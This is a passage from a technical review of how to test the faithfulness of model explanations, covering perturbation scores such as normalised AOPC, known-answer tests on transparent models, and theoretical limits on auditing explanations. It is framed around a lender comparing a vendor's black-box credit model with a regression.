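This would affect the model families unequally. For logistic regression and the tree ensembles, encoding turns each categorical case attribute into several yes-or-no columns. For the networks, the early version changes the raw attributes, many of which have more than two values. This fault could explain why the random forest used many case attributes but hardly responded when they changed. It could also contribute to logistic regression's high LOD@10, since case attributes with large coefficients could not score above zero on the yardstick. However, a comment in the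 pseudocode mentions static attributes, so the rule may be meant only for columns with a single value, and the program that produced the results may handle yes-or-no columns correctly.

Picking evenly among distinct values also makes rare values common. If a step is absent from 95 percent of cases and occurs one to four times in the rest, shuffling would leave most cases at zero, but the pseudocode would give every case without the step a count between one and four. The pseudocode also changes each column separately, so an attribute's minimum can end up above its maximum. The models then make predictions for cases that could not exist.

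This may explain why changing one type of attribute flipped 91 percent of a model's predictions on BPIC2015(1). If the new predictions were unrelated to the old ones but kept the same mix of outcomes, at most half would flip, and only 18 percent would if the model predicted one outcome in 90 percent of cases. The 91 percent figure suggests that the new values moved nearly all predictions towards the same outcome.

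The networks have the opposite pattern, with extremely low functional complexity for event and control-flow attributes. Stevens and De Smedt say this casts considerable doubt on the attention-based explanations. But on BPIC2015(1), where the outcome depends on the order of two steps, a network that ignored the steps would be unlikely to reach an AUC of 90. The networks' values may be fractions and the other models' percentages, in which case a network's 0.3 would mean 30 percent.

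### Explanations that need access to the model

Functional complexity requires only queries to the model. Parsimony, IRC and LOD@10 also require an explanation. Stevens and De Smedt used explanations that depend on the model's internals, such as Tree SHAP values and attention weights, so the lender would have to score the vendor's trees with a different explainer, such as Kernel SHAP.

The choice of explainer affects the comparison between black boxes too. By IRC, Tree SHAP on XGBoost was more faithful than attention on the recurrent network in 9 of 13 tasks, and than attention on the convolutional network in 12. Stevens and De Smedt find this counterintuitive, because attention takes part in computing the prediction. They suggest that attention explains how a network represents data more than how it processes data. Some of SHAP's advantage may come from its resemblance to the measure used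 to judge faithfulness, since both estimate how a model's output depends on the value of each attribute.

### Other evaluations on process data

Velmurugan and colleagues avoided comparisons between model families by testing LIME and SHAP on XGBoost alone, using three event logs. They explained each prediction ten times, and SHAP's explanations were significantly more stable than LIME's. To measure fidelity, they found the 10 percent of attributes that appeared most often in the explanations and gave them values outside the ranges that the explanations had named. The score is the average relative change in the predicted probability:

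F = average of |Y(x) − Y(x*)| / Y(x)

Y(x) is the original probability, and Y(x*) is the probability after the change. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 gives a score of 0.25, and a larger change in probability is better evidence for the explanation. Ten percent of the columns is about 13 in the 134-column encoding and about 165 in the 1,654-column encoding, so the longer encoding allows many more changes. This could raise its score even if the explanation were no better. Stevens and De Smedt report that a follow-up by the same group found only low to moderate faithfulness.

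Later work focuses more on the order of steps. *Uncovering Patterns for Local Explanations in Outcome-Based Predictive Process Monitoring* (2024) presents PABLO, which searches alternative versions of a case for patterns of steps that support or flip the prediction. The paper reports high fidelity on real event logs. *Explainable predictive process monitoring* (2024) tested explanation plots with users and found the plots understandable overall, though this varied by plot and level of expertise.

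*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) addresses the problem of impossible cases with a program called AC4PM. The program searches for the smallest set of changed steps that would alter the model's prediction. It queries the model on recorded cases and on new ones from a simulator of the process, so the altered cases stay consistent with how the process behaves.

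This also helps when two steps are each enough to cause the prediction. Suppose a model refuses a loan if either of two warning steps is in the log, and one application has both. The loan is still refused if only one step is removed, so a test that changes one step at a time gives both zero importance for that application. Under the definition that Yaacov and colleagues approximate, each step has a responsibility of one half, because both must change to reverse the refusal.

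AC4PM's explanations were generally more stable and shorter than those of LIME and SHAP on 22 datasets from nine event logs, and they took a practical amount of computation, although explanations can be stable and short without being faithful to the model.

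## Controlled tests of faithfulness scores across models

A low faithfulness score can result from a flaw in the score itself, as the low ranking scores for logistic regression's coefficients showed. Researchers can check for this by scoring an explanation they already know to be correct. The results are clearest for a widely used group of scores computed by removing input features and measuring how the prediction changes.

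### Removing features in order

If an explanation ranks features correctly, removing the highest-ranked ones should change the prediction quickly, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should hardly change it. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) removes the features one at a time and averages the fall in the output:

AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x without the first i features in the order)]

N is the number of features. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when the highest-ranked features are removed first, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the AOPC when the lowest-ranked features are removed first, so a low value is good. Removing a feature usually means replacing it with a neutral value, such as zero or, in text, a symbol that stands for a missing word.

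Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, test these scores on two linear models:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When all four inputs are 1, both models return 1.0, and each feature's exact contribution is its coefficient. Removing f₁'s features one at a time, from largest contribution to smallest, lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.75. Removing them in the opposite order lowers it by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, so sufficiency is 0.50. The same calculation gives f₂ a comprehensiveness of 0.90 and a sufficiency of 0.35. Both explanations are exactly right, but f₂ scores better because it relies mostly on one feature. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be desirable, but argue that it should be measured separately, for example with entropy.

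The gap can be much wider with more features. Suppose the lender's regression has 24 features that contribute equally to an output of 1. Its exact explanation gets 0.52 on both scores. A one-question tree that is given the same 24 features but uses only the debt ratio gets a near-perfect 1.00 and 0.04. Both models are transparent and both explanations are exact, so the gap does not come from a difference in faithfulness.

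Interactions change the scores too. Edin and colleagues use two more models, one built from OR and the other from AND:

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄)

Removing x₁ alone doesn't change the OR model's output, because x₂ is still there, but removing either input lowers the AND model's output by the full 0.7. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removal and recorded the lowest and highest AOPC for each model.

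| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| f₁, several features | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| f₂, mostly one feature | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| f₃, OR | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| f₄, AND | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible order for the AND model scores 0.65 on comprehensiveness, higher than the best possible order for the OR model. An auditor who compared the models on this metric would prefer a completely wrong explanation of the AND model to a perfect explanation of the OR model.

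Even a logistic regression can behave like the OR model when its output is a probability. Suppose its constant is −3 and two features each add 6 to the log-odds. Removing one feature lowers the probability of default from almost 1.00 to 0.95, and removing the second lowers it to 0.05. On the log-odds scale, each removal lowers the output by 6. The AOPC limits of a transparent model therefore also depend on whether the auditor uses probabilities or log-odds.

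### Scaling by the best and worst order

Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score by the limits of the model and input in question:

Normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The printed formula subtracts the highest value in the numerator instead of the lowest, which would give scores between −1 and 0. The paper's algorithm subtracts the lowest, as above, and gives scores between 0 and 1. With the lowest value subtracted, the exact explanations of f₁ and f₂ both get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, as they should.

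Computing plain AOPC takes N queries per case, where N is the number of features, but finding its limits takes many more. A model's output depends on which features are missing, not the order in which they were removed, so an auditor who stores the answers can search exactly with one query per subset, or about 17 million for 24 features. Edin and colleagues give a higher figure of N!, the number of possible orders, which is about 6 × 10²³ for 24 features. Even 17 million queries are too many to repeat for every applicant.

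The version that needs fewer queries uses beam search, which keeps only the B most promising orders at each step and extends those. It takes about B × N² queries, or 2,880 for 24 features and B = 5. That may be practical for a sample of a few hundred applications, if the vendor allows so many queries. The auditor can reuse the limits for every explainer tested on the same model and cases.

A narrow beam can miss the true limits. In the OR model, the first removal never has an effect, so x₁ and x₃ are tied as first choices for a search with a beam of 1. If the search starts with x₃, it next removes x₄ and finds a highest AOPC of 0.40 instead of 0.60. Edin and colleagues recommend doubling the beam until the limits stop changing.

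One problem that remains after normalisation is that no single ranking gives an OR or AND model perfect scores for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In the toy model f₃, the best comprehensiveness requires removing x₁ and x₂ first. Reversing that order gives an AOPC of 0.40, while the lowest possible is 0.325, so the normalised sufficiency is 0.27 instead of 0. For f₄, it is at best 0.64. An auditor who averages the two normalised scores would therefore still favour additive models.

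The other problem arises when all features contribute about equally. If the contributions are 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the AOPC can only range from 0.6175 to 0.6325. An explanation that swaps the largest and the smallest is wrong by at most 0.02 on any feature, but it gets a normalised score of 0, the worst possible. If the contributions are exactly equal, the formula divides by zero. Reporting the range next to the score would help, since a very small range means the order of the features hardly matters.

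### Tests on twelve language models

Edin and colleagues then measured the limits on twelve language models, each based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2 and trained on one of five datasets. Three of the datasets contain reviews labelled by sentiment, one contains news articles labelled by topic, and one contains sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second. They explained the predictions with eight attribution methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and attention weights.

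An exhaustive search of every removal order on 339 short Yelp reviews found that the highest possible AOPC was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model, so their raw scores are not comparable. The comparison doesn't show whether architecture or training data caused the gap, because the models differ in both.

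On longer texts, they used beam search and used Kendall's rank correlation (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones) to compare the rankings before and after normalisation.

| Dataset | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Ranking of models: sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
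| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation mostly preserved the ranking of the attribution methods but changed the ranking of the models more. Edin and colleagues call this pattern consistent across the datasets, but sufficiency on SNLI is an exception. The correlations for SNLI and AG News are also coarse because only three of the models were trained on each, so one swapped pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

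Plain AOPC therefore seems adequate for choosing an explainer for one model, but not for choosing between models. Edin and colleagues found eleven earlier studies that used it to compare models, for instance to argue that a new training method produces more faithful explanations. They did not rerun those studies, so the conclusions are in doubt but have not been refuted.

Normalisation had a larger effect on short texts. Edin and colleagues suggest that most words in a long text don't affect the prediction, so both limits move towards their ideal values of 0 and 1. If this is right, normalisation should have a large effect on credit data, where a model may have only 24 features and use most of them.

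Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa fits the attribution methods' assumptions less well, for instance because its features interact more, but they haven't tested this. A low normalised score may therefore still be due to the explainer.

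All twelve models were transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The only transparent models Edin and colleagues tested were toy functions, and none of their experiments compared a real regression with a real ensemble.

Pereira and colleagues come closer to that comparison because they applied their three shared explainers to three model families, including logistic regression and random forests, across 32 tabular datasets. Explanation quality did not always follow predictive performance, and seemed to depend most on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features. Selectivity, one of their two faithfulness scores, is computed by removing features in order without normalisation, so it has the same fault as AOPC when used to compare model families.

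Their other score, Faithfulness Estimate, removes features one at a time and correlates the changes in output with the attributions. This suits linear models, and the exact explanations of f₁ and f₂ both get a perfect 1. The AND model also gets 1 if the explanation splits each pair's contribution equally. The score is undefined for the OR model because removing any single feature leaves the output unchanged. Edin and colleagues find a similar problem with sensitivity-n, which tests whether the attributions of removed features add up to the change in output. For x₁ OR x₂, each attribution would have to be 0 because removing either feature alone changes nothing, but the two would also have to add up to 1.

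Klein and colleagues analyse only rankings of explainers because they consider raw metric scores too skewed and hard to interpret. Using rankings avoids the problem of units, but a ranking of explainers within each model doesn't show which model has the better explanation.

### Models with known answers

The exact contributions of f₁ and f₂ serve as the ground truth. Other researchers have built larger tests on the same idea, taking the ground truth from one of two sources.

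Some tests take the correct explanation from the data. They generate labels from chosen features, train a model on them, and check whether the explanation names those features. *OpenXAI* (2022) describes the flaw in this method. If the labels depend only on features A and B, but the model has learned to use C and D, an explanation that correctly names C and D will count as wrong. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows this kind of mismatch between a trained neural network and its data.

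The safer source of correct explanations is the model itself, if it is transparent. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) used such models to test LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance on 20 datasets. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 formulas with up to 1,024 features. Each formula was a sum of terms, some combining two or three features, and each term's contribution could be computed exactly. The explainers could only query the formulas. The explainers' errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction. SHAP did best. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the formulas, especially complicated ones with many features, which makes its average look better than it should.

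Carmichael and Scheirer repeated the test on real data with two kinds of additive model, one that adds up smooth curves and one that adds up the outputs of small neural networks. The table gives the cosine distance between the explanation and the true contributions, which is 0 if they are proportional and 1 if they are unrelated.

| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
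| Boston house prices | Curves | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.340 |
| Boston house prices | Small networks | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Curves | 0.781 | 0.000 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Small networks | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.328 |
| FICO (home equity credit) | Curves | 0.949 | 0.003 | 0.795 |
| FICO (home equity credit) | Small networks | 0.193 | 0.001 | 0.761 |

LIME did far worse on the curves, which people can read, than on the networks. On the credit data, its explanations of the curves were almost unrelated to the truth. A lender that ran LIME on both models to treat them equally could therefore give the transparent one a lower score, even though a perfect explanation of that model already exists.

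The definition of a contribution explains part of these results. Suppose one term of the model is x² and x is 3, so the term contributes 9. The line that best matches the curve near that point is 6x − 9. Carmichael and Scheirer multiply LIME's slope, 6, by the feature's value, 3, and get 18. LIME then fails the test even though the line correctly describes how the output changes near 3. The test favors SHAP because, for an additive model with no interactions, a SHAP value is by definition the term's contribution minus its average, and the test adds the average back. SHAP's near-zero errors therefore mainly confirm that the program calculates SHAP values correctly.

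The same issue affects *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026). Its tabular test uses a neural network with three features, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The test defines a feature's true importance as the change in output when that feature drops by one step. It scores explanations by their overlap with these true importances, where 1 is perfect.

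| Explainer | Overlap with the key |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE (rule-based) | 0.784 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

A one-step change is almost the same as a gradient, so the gradient method was bound to do well. Kernel SHAP measures contributions relative to a baseline, here zero, and can measure them correctly while scoring 0.60. On black-and-white images, LIME came last on overlap, at 0.293, and first on a score for whether important regions rank above random ones, at 0.932. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly finds that faithfulness criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

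Guidotti built an earlier test in 2021 from rule-based classifiers instead of trained models. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that it can only test explainers that work from inputs and outputs, though this doesn't matter to an auditor with only query access. Carmichael and Scheirer class it among tests with inexact ground truth, because such tests estimate contributions with a proxy such as a gradient.

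### Known answers for the scores themselves

Transparent models can also be used to test the faithfulness scores. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. To explain a prediction, they listed the pixels that the tree checked to reach it. They treated these explanations as perfect and computed four faithfulness scores for them, including region perturbation, which is a form of AOPC. The best score was 30 percent away from the expected value, and they concluded that none of the four is reliable enough for real use.

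That conclusion is probably too strong, because some of the shortfall may come from the trees' explanations, which serve as the ground truth. They weight each pixel by impurity, which reflects how well a split sorted the training data, not how much the pixel affects a single prediction. In one dataset the background is black, so many of the pixels a tree checks are already black. If the test removes pixels by blackening them, removing these doesn't change the prediction, even though the tree checked them. The expected value is also questionable for region perturbation, since the exact explanations of f₁ and f₂ have different AOPC values and neither reaches 1.

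### From transparent models to black boxes

Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that fails on additive models should not be expected to work on black boxes, which usually contain more interactions. This is a reasonable warning but not a strict rule. LIME did better on their additive networks than on the curves, so models that are harder to read aren't always harder to explain.

Success on a linear model is much weaker evidence, especially for LIME, because its linear approximations fit such a model better than they fit the vendor's trees. Carmichael and Scheirer found that errors grow as interactions are added.

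Known answers also become less informative as models become more complex. If a term depends on two features, there is no single correct way to divide its contribution between them. Carmichael and Scheirer instead add up the explainer's numbers for both features and compare the sum with the term. But if all the features interact, there is only one group, and any explainer whose numbers add up to the prediction gets a perfect score. They acknowledge that this would make the test meaningless for most deep neural networks, and report a separate measure of how finely the groups match.

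Known-answer tests are therefore most useful for finding faults. They can show that a score penalises a correct explanation, or that an explainer misses effects it should find, but they can't certify an explanation of the vendor's trees. A lender could still run a useful test on its own regression by withholding the coefficients, explaining the model through queries alone, and comparing the result with the true contributions. If the explainer does badly on the regression, the lender should not assume that the trees themselves are the reason for a low score on the vendor's model.

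### Models with nearly equal error

Explanations can also be tested without knowing the correct ones. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) check whether explanations behave consistently across models that predict about equally well. They trained 85 models from six families, including linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks, on California house prices and red wine quality, and kept those whose mean squared error was within 15 percent of the best.

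Sixteen models qualified on the housing data, all boosted trees. On the wine data, 27 qualified, including 16 random forests or similar ensembles and 11 boosted models. No linear model came close enough on either dataset, so the study compares only black boxes with one another and leaves the lender's question unanswered.

Spieker and colleagues shifted individual features by a fixed amount and checked five relations that should hold if the explanations are faithful. The table shows how often each relation failed.

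| Expected relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the output more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Models with different top features are each more sensitive to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | – |
| Shifting features with almost no attribution changes little | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
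| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations usually identified an influential feature, but the sizes of the attributions were much less reliable. When the explanations gave two models different top features, the difference seldom matched a difference in the models' behaviour, and random attributions would have done about as well. The top features differed in only 10 to 12 percent of pairs with SHAP and at most 3 percent with LIME.

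On the wine data, LIME ranked the same feature first for virtually every model and input. Spieker and colleagues caution against taking this as proof that the models agree. One feature may dominate in all of them, or LIME may fail to show differences between them. An auditor who saw matching LIME explanations for two models would face the same uncertainty.

Some of the failures may again come from comparing different quantities. In the toy credit model, an applicant whose debt ratio equals the 25 percent average has a SHAP value of zero for debt, but raising the ratio by 10 percentage points still adds 0.8 to the log-odds. This would count as a failure on the test, although the SHAP value is correct.

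Spieker and colleagues used only 50 test cases per dataset and say that the results depend on the size of the shift. They suggest using the scores to choose among models with similar error, which is risky for their AOPC figures because they did not normalise them. Their check that removing top features first has a larger effect than removing them last is safer, because it depends only on the sign of the difference. The size of the difference varies between f₁ (0.25) and f₂ (0.55) even though both explanations are exact.

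### Unrealistic inputs

Removing a feature, like computing partial dependence, can create impossible inputs, such as an applicant with three open loans and a debt ratio of zero. The output could then fall because the input is unrealistic rather than because the feature is important.

The choice of replacement value can also change how important a feature appears in one model family but not in another. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 40 percent, replacing the ratio with zero lowers the log-odds in the toy regression by 3.2, while replacing it with the average of 25 percent lowers them by 1.2. The one-question tree gives the same answer for both replacements because both are below its threshold of 34 percent.

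Edin and colleagues found a similar difference among language models. They replaced words with a mask symbol, but GPT-2 doesn't have one, so for that model they used the end-of-text symbol. GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar, as if it hardly mattered which words were replaced first. The researchers suspect that end-of-text symbols in the middle of a sentence quickly confused the model.

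Several remedies exist, but most need more than query access:

- Developers can train the model on inputs with missing parts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2026) describe FunnyBirds, a collection of synthetic bird images whose training set includes birds without beaks, wings or other parts, so a removed part is nothing new to the model. An auditor can't retrain the vendor's trees in this way.
- *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this a condition of faithfulness. An intervention counts only if the developer trained the model on such changed inputs or explicitly regularised it for them. The vendor would have to disclose which changes qualify.
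- Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, cites work that weakens the internal representation of a word instead of deleting it. This makes the input less unnatural but requires access to the network's internals.
- In their tabular test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues change a feature by only one step, so its value always stays within the valid range. This needs only queries. It works without further care because their three features vary independently, which debt and income do not.

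The lender's most practical option may be to take replacement values from applicants who are similar in other respects, and to use the same replacements for both models. This would avoid most impossible applications, but a feature that the others largely determine would barely change, so the test could miss a model's reliance on it.

### Removing the same amount

Faithfulness scores are also hard to compare when explanations differ in length. Removing the ten words that one explanation names will usually change a prediction more than removing the two that another names, regardless of which explanation is more faithful. Sun's 2026 thesis offers a solution for explanations of text. It compares explanations that list single words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. The top pair of phrases may contain six words, while the top single-word entry contains one.

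Sun therefore sets a threshold for each input by counting the distinct words in the top k pairs of phrases. The test then removes enough of the top single words, or top pairs of words, to reach the same total. If the top pair of phrases has six distinct words, the test removes the top six single words, or the top three pairs of words if no word repeats.

The thesis defines comprehensiveness and sufficiency slightly differently from Edin and colleagues. In the thesis, comprehensiveness is how often removing the listed words changes the predicted class, and sufficiency is how often keeping only those words preserves it. High values are good for both, whereas under Edin and colleagues' definition, sufficiency should be low.

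Sun compared the types in 12 combinations of two models, two datasets and three attribution techniques. Single words had the best comprehensiveness in seven combinations and pairs of words in five. Pairs of phrases never had the best comprehensiveness, probably because phrases include words that don't affect the prediction. They did better on sufficiency. Without the threshold, pairs of phrases would have had an unfair advantage because they remove more text.

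The threshold makes explanation types comparable for one model, but it doesn't remove differences between models. Removing the top feature lowers the output by 0.4 in f₁ and by 0.7 in f₂, even though each explanation is exact and each test removes one feature. A lender that wants to compare four reasons from the vendor with a 24-term regression would need to remove four features from each, then normalise the results against those for the best and worst sets of four. It should count features as they appear in the raw application, because the two models may encode them differently.

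## What theory says about checking explanations by queries

Tests on particular models can show that a score or an explainer fails, but not that a better one would succeed. Researchers have proved limits that apply to any method of checking explanations. Most of these limits concern the worst case, so an audit of a specific model may be easier.

### Auditing from a sample of cases

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor who does not trust the provider, since a provider can shape explanations to look good. The auditor could be a regulator or a group of applicants who pool their refusal letters. The auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with the model's yes-or-no decision and the provider's explanation, and cannot query the model on other cases.

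Their definition of a local explanation is a region around a case plus a simple classifier that should match the model inside that region. Suppose the vendor explains a refusal with the rule "we refuse applicants with a debt ratio above 34 percent and at least two late payments". The region contains everyone who meets both conditions, and the classifier always outputs "refuse". Researchers call this kind of explanation an anchor. LIME and gradient-based explanations fit the definition less directly. Their region is a small ball around the case, and their classifier is linear. SHAP does not fit, because it is unclear which region or classifier a set of SHAP values describes.

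The local loss is the share of realistic cases in the region on which the simple classifier g and the model f disagree:

L(x) = Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in the region of x]

If 200 of 10,000 applicants meet both conditions and the vendor's model approves 10 of them, the local loss is 0.05. The explainability loss is the share of all cases whose local loss reaches a limit γ that the auditor chooses:

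L_γ = Pr[L(x) ≥ γ]

With γ = 0.10, the rule above is acceptable. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this threshold to an average because it distinguishes a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

The local mass of an explanation measures the size of its region as the probability that a random case falls in it, which is 0.02 in the example. The locality, λ, is the smallest local mass of any explanation. A low loss means little unless the regions are reasonably large, because an explanation whose region contains only the applicant has a local loss of zero but merely repeats the decision.

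### How many cases the auditor needs

The lower bound applies to every auditor. For any λ below a certain size, there are a model and a set of anchors for which the auditor's estimate of the explainability loss is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases n satisfies

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of two error tolerances, one for the limit γ and one for the final estimate. The proof uses c₀ = 1/2592 and c₁ = 8. It requires tolerances below 1/48 and, roughly, at least one feature that varies continuously. For small ε, the bound is nearly proportional to 1/λ, so halving the smallest region nearly doubles the data needed.

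A simplified example shows why. In one world, the vendor's explanations are wrong for 20 percent of cases in half of the regions and never wrong in the other half. In the other world, they are wrong for 10 percent of cases in every region. With γ = 0.15, the explainability loss is 50 percent in the first world and zero in the second. An auditor who sees only one case per region cannot tell the worlds apart, because 10 percent of cases disagree in both. Two cases from the same region would help, because both disagree 2 percent of the time in the first world and 1 percent in the second. The full proof uses error rates for which even several cases per region give no information.

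Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe an auditor that succeeds. It splits the cases into two groups and uses the second group to check the explanations given for the first. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, where ε₁ is the relative tolerance for γ and ε₂ is the tolerance for the final estimate. Suppose γ is 0.10, ε₁ is 0.5, ε₂ is 0.1, and the auditor wants to succeed nine times in ten. By the constants in the algorithm, the first group then has about 29,000 cases, and each region must contain about 1,960 cases from the second. If every region covers at least 5 percent of applicants, the second group needs about 39,000 cases plus a safety margin. If the smallest region covers 0.1 percent, it needs about 2 million.

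### Small regions in high dimensions

Regions can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres with nearly equal radii. The model assigns "yes" to the inner and outer spheres and "no" to the middle one. Suppose an explanation of a case on the outer sphere consists of a ball, which is its region, and a linear classifier. Either the explanation is wrong on at least a sixth of its region, or the region's mass is at most 3^(1 − d), where d is the number of dimensions. This is because a large ball contains parts of several spheres, which a single flat boundary can't separate. A ball small enough to avoid this covers a tiny part of the outer sphere, which shrinks exponentially as d grows.

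With 24 dimensions, the number of features in the lender's data, the region's mass is at most 1 in 94 billion. An auditor would need at least 94 billion random cases to expect one in the region, and the LendingClub data contain only about 39,000. With regions this small and a tolerance of 1 percent, the lower bound implies that 480 million cases can be too few.

Credit applications do not lie on spheres, so the lender's regions may be much larger. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that anchors can be auditable on tabular data with few features. The lender can check how large its regions are by counting how many past applicants meet the conditions in each of the vendor's explanations.

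One weakness of the bounds is that a single tiny region can make λ tiny, even if it affects hardly anyone. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) give newer bounds that avoid this. They study how to estimate the average decision in each region, which checking an anchor requires, and measure the average squared error over all cases. The amount of data needed depends mainly on the largest number of cases that can be chosen so that none lies in another's region. If that number is at most 50, regions with a mass of 0.0001 or less can belong to at most 1 percent of applicants, so errors there barely affect the average. The audit still needs a lot of data when there are many small, separate regions, and Bressan and colleagues see their result as support for the 2024 one.

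The difficulty also disappears when one explanation covers every case, because the region of a global surrogate has a mass of 1 and every case helps to test it. If the surrogate tree agrees with the vendor's model on 93 percent of 10,000 random applications, the margin of error is about half a percentage point, however many features there are. A comparison between models therefore needs far fewer queries to verify global explanations than to verify a separate explanation for every applicant.

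### Auditors who choose their queries

The lender has an advantage over the auditor in the theorem because it can choose which applications to submit. To test the vendor's rule about debt and late payments, it can submit only applications that meet both conditions. If the model refuses all 29 such applications, drawn at random, the lender can be 95 percent confident that the local loss is below 0.10. It needs the same number of applications whether the region covers 5 percent of applicants or one in a billion.

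The lower bound therefore does not apply to this kind of audit, but the local loss is still hard to estimate in small regions. It is defined over realistic applicants, and a nearly empty region has no records to draw them from. The lender would have to invent applicants, and its estimate would depend on how it did so.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access, such as the model's parameters or training data, but leave open which kinds would be enough. Letting auditors choose their queries gives them slightly more access, but does not remove every limit. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that auditing fairness between groups requires a minimum number of queries even when the auditor picks each one.

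If queries are expensive, the model's owner could run most of them. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a method in which the owner evaluates many cases to support a public claim about the model, and an auditor verifies the claim by checking far fewer. The method covers any claim about how often a yes-or-no criterion holds. In principle, that could include how often an explanation disagrees with the model, although the paper does not discuss explanations.

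Certainty requires many more queries than a good estimate. Suppose all 24 features are yes-or-no and the vendor says that high debt always leads to refusal. An exception could occur in any combination of the other 23 features, so to confirm the claim, an auditor who knows nothing else about the model must try all 2²³ combinations, or about 8.4 million. An auditor with the model's description can often find the answer faster, and how much faster depends on the model family.

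### Comparing families by the cost of answering questions

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turn this into a way to rank families. For a given question, one family is more interpretable than another if answering the question belongs to an easier class of computational problems. They consider models with yes-or-no features and decisions, and ask four questions:

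- Can changing at most k features reverse the decision?
- Do some k or fewer of the applicant's feature values guarantee the decision, whatever the other values are? Such a set is a sufficient reason.
- Is a particular set of feature values a sufficient reason?
- If some features are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to "yes"?

The linear models are weighted sums with a cut-off, like a logistic regression used to refuse everyone above a certain risk. The tree-like models are free binary decision diagrams, which include decision trees but also allow branches to merge.

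| Question | Tree-like diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting combinations | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For the other entries, nobody knows a polynomial method, and most researchers believe none exists. They also believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

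Linear models make the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason easy to find because their features can be ranked by weight. Suppose a model refuses an applicant when 4a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 5, where each letter is 1 if the applicant has a certain warning sign and 0 otherwise. An applicant with a, b and c scores 9. Removing the heaviest sign leaves 5, which is still a refusal, but removing the two heaviest leaves 2, so the smallest change involves two features. The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason. No single sign guarantees refusal, but a and b add up to 7, so together they guarantee it whatever the other values are.

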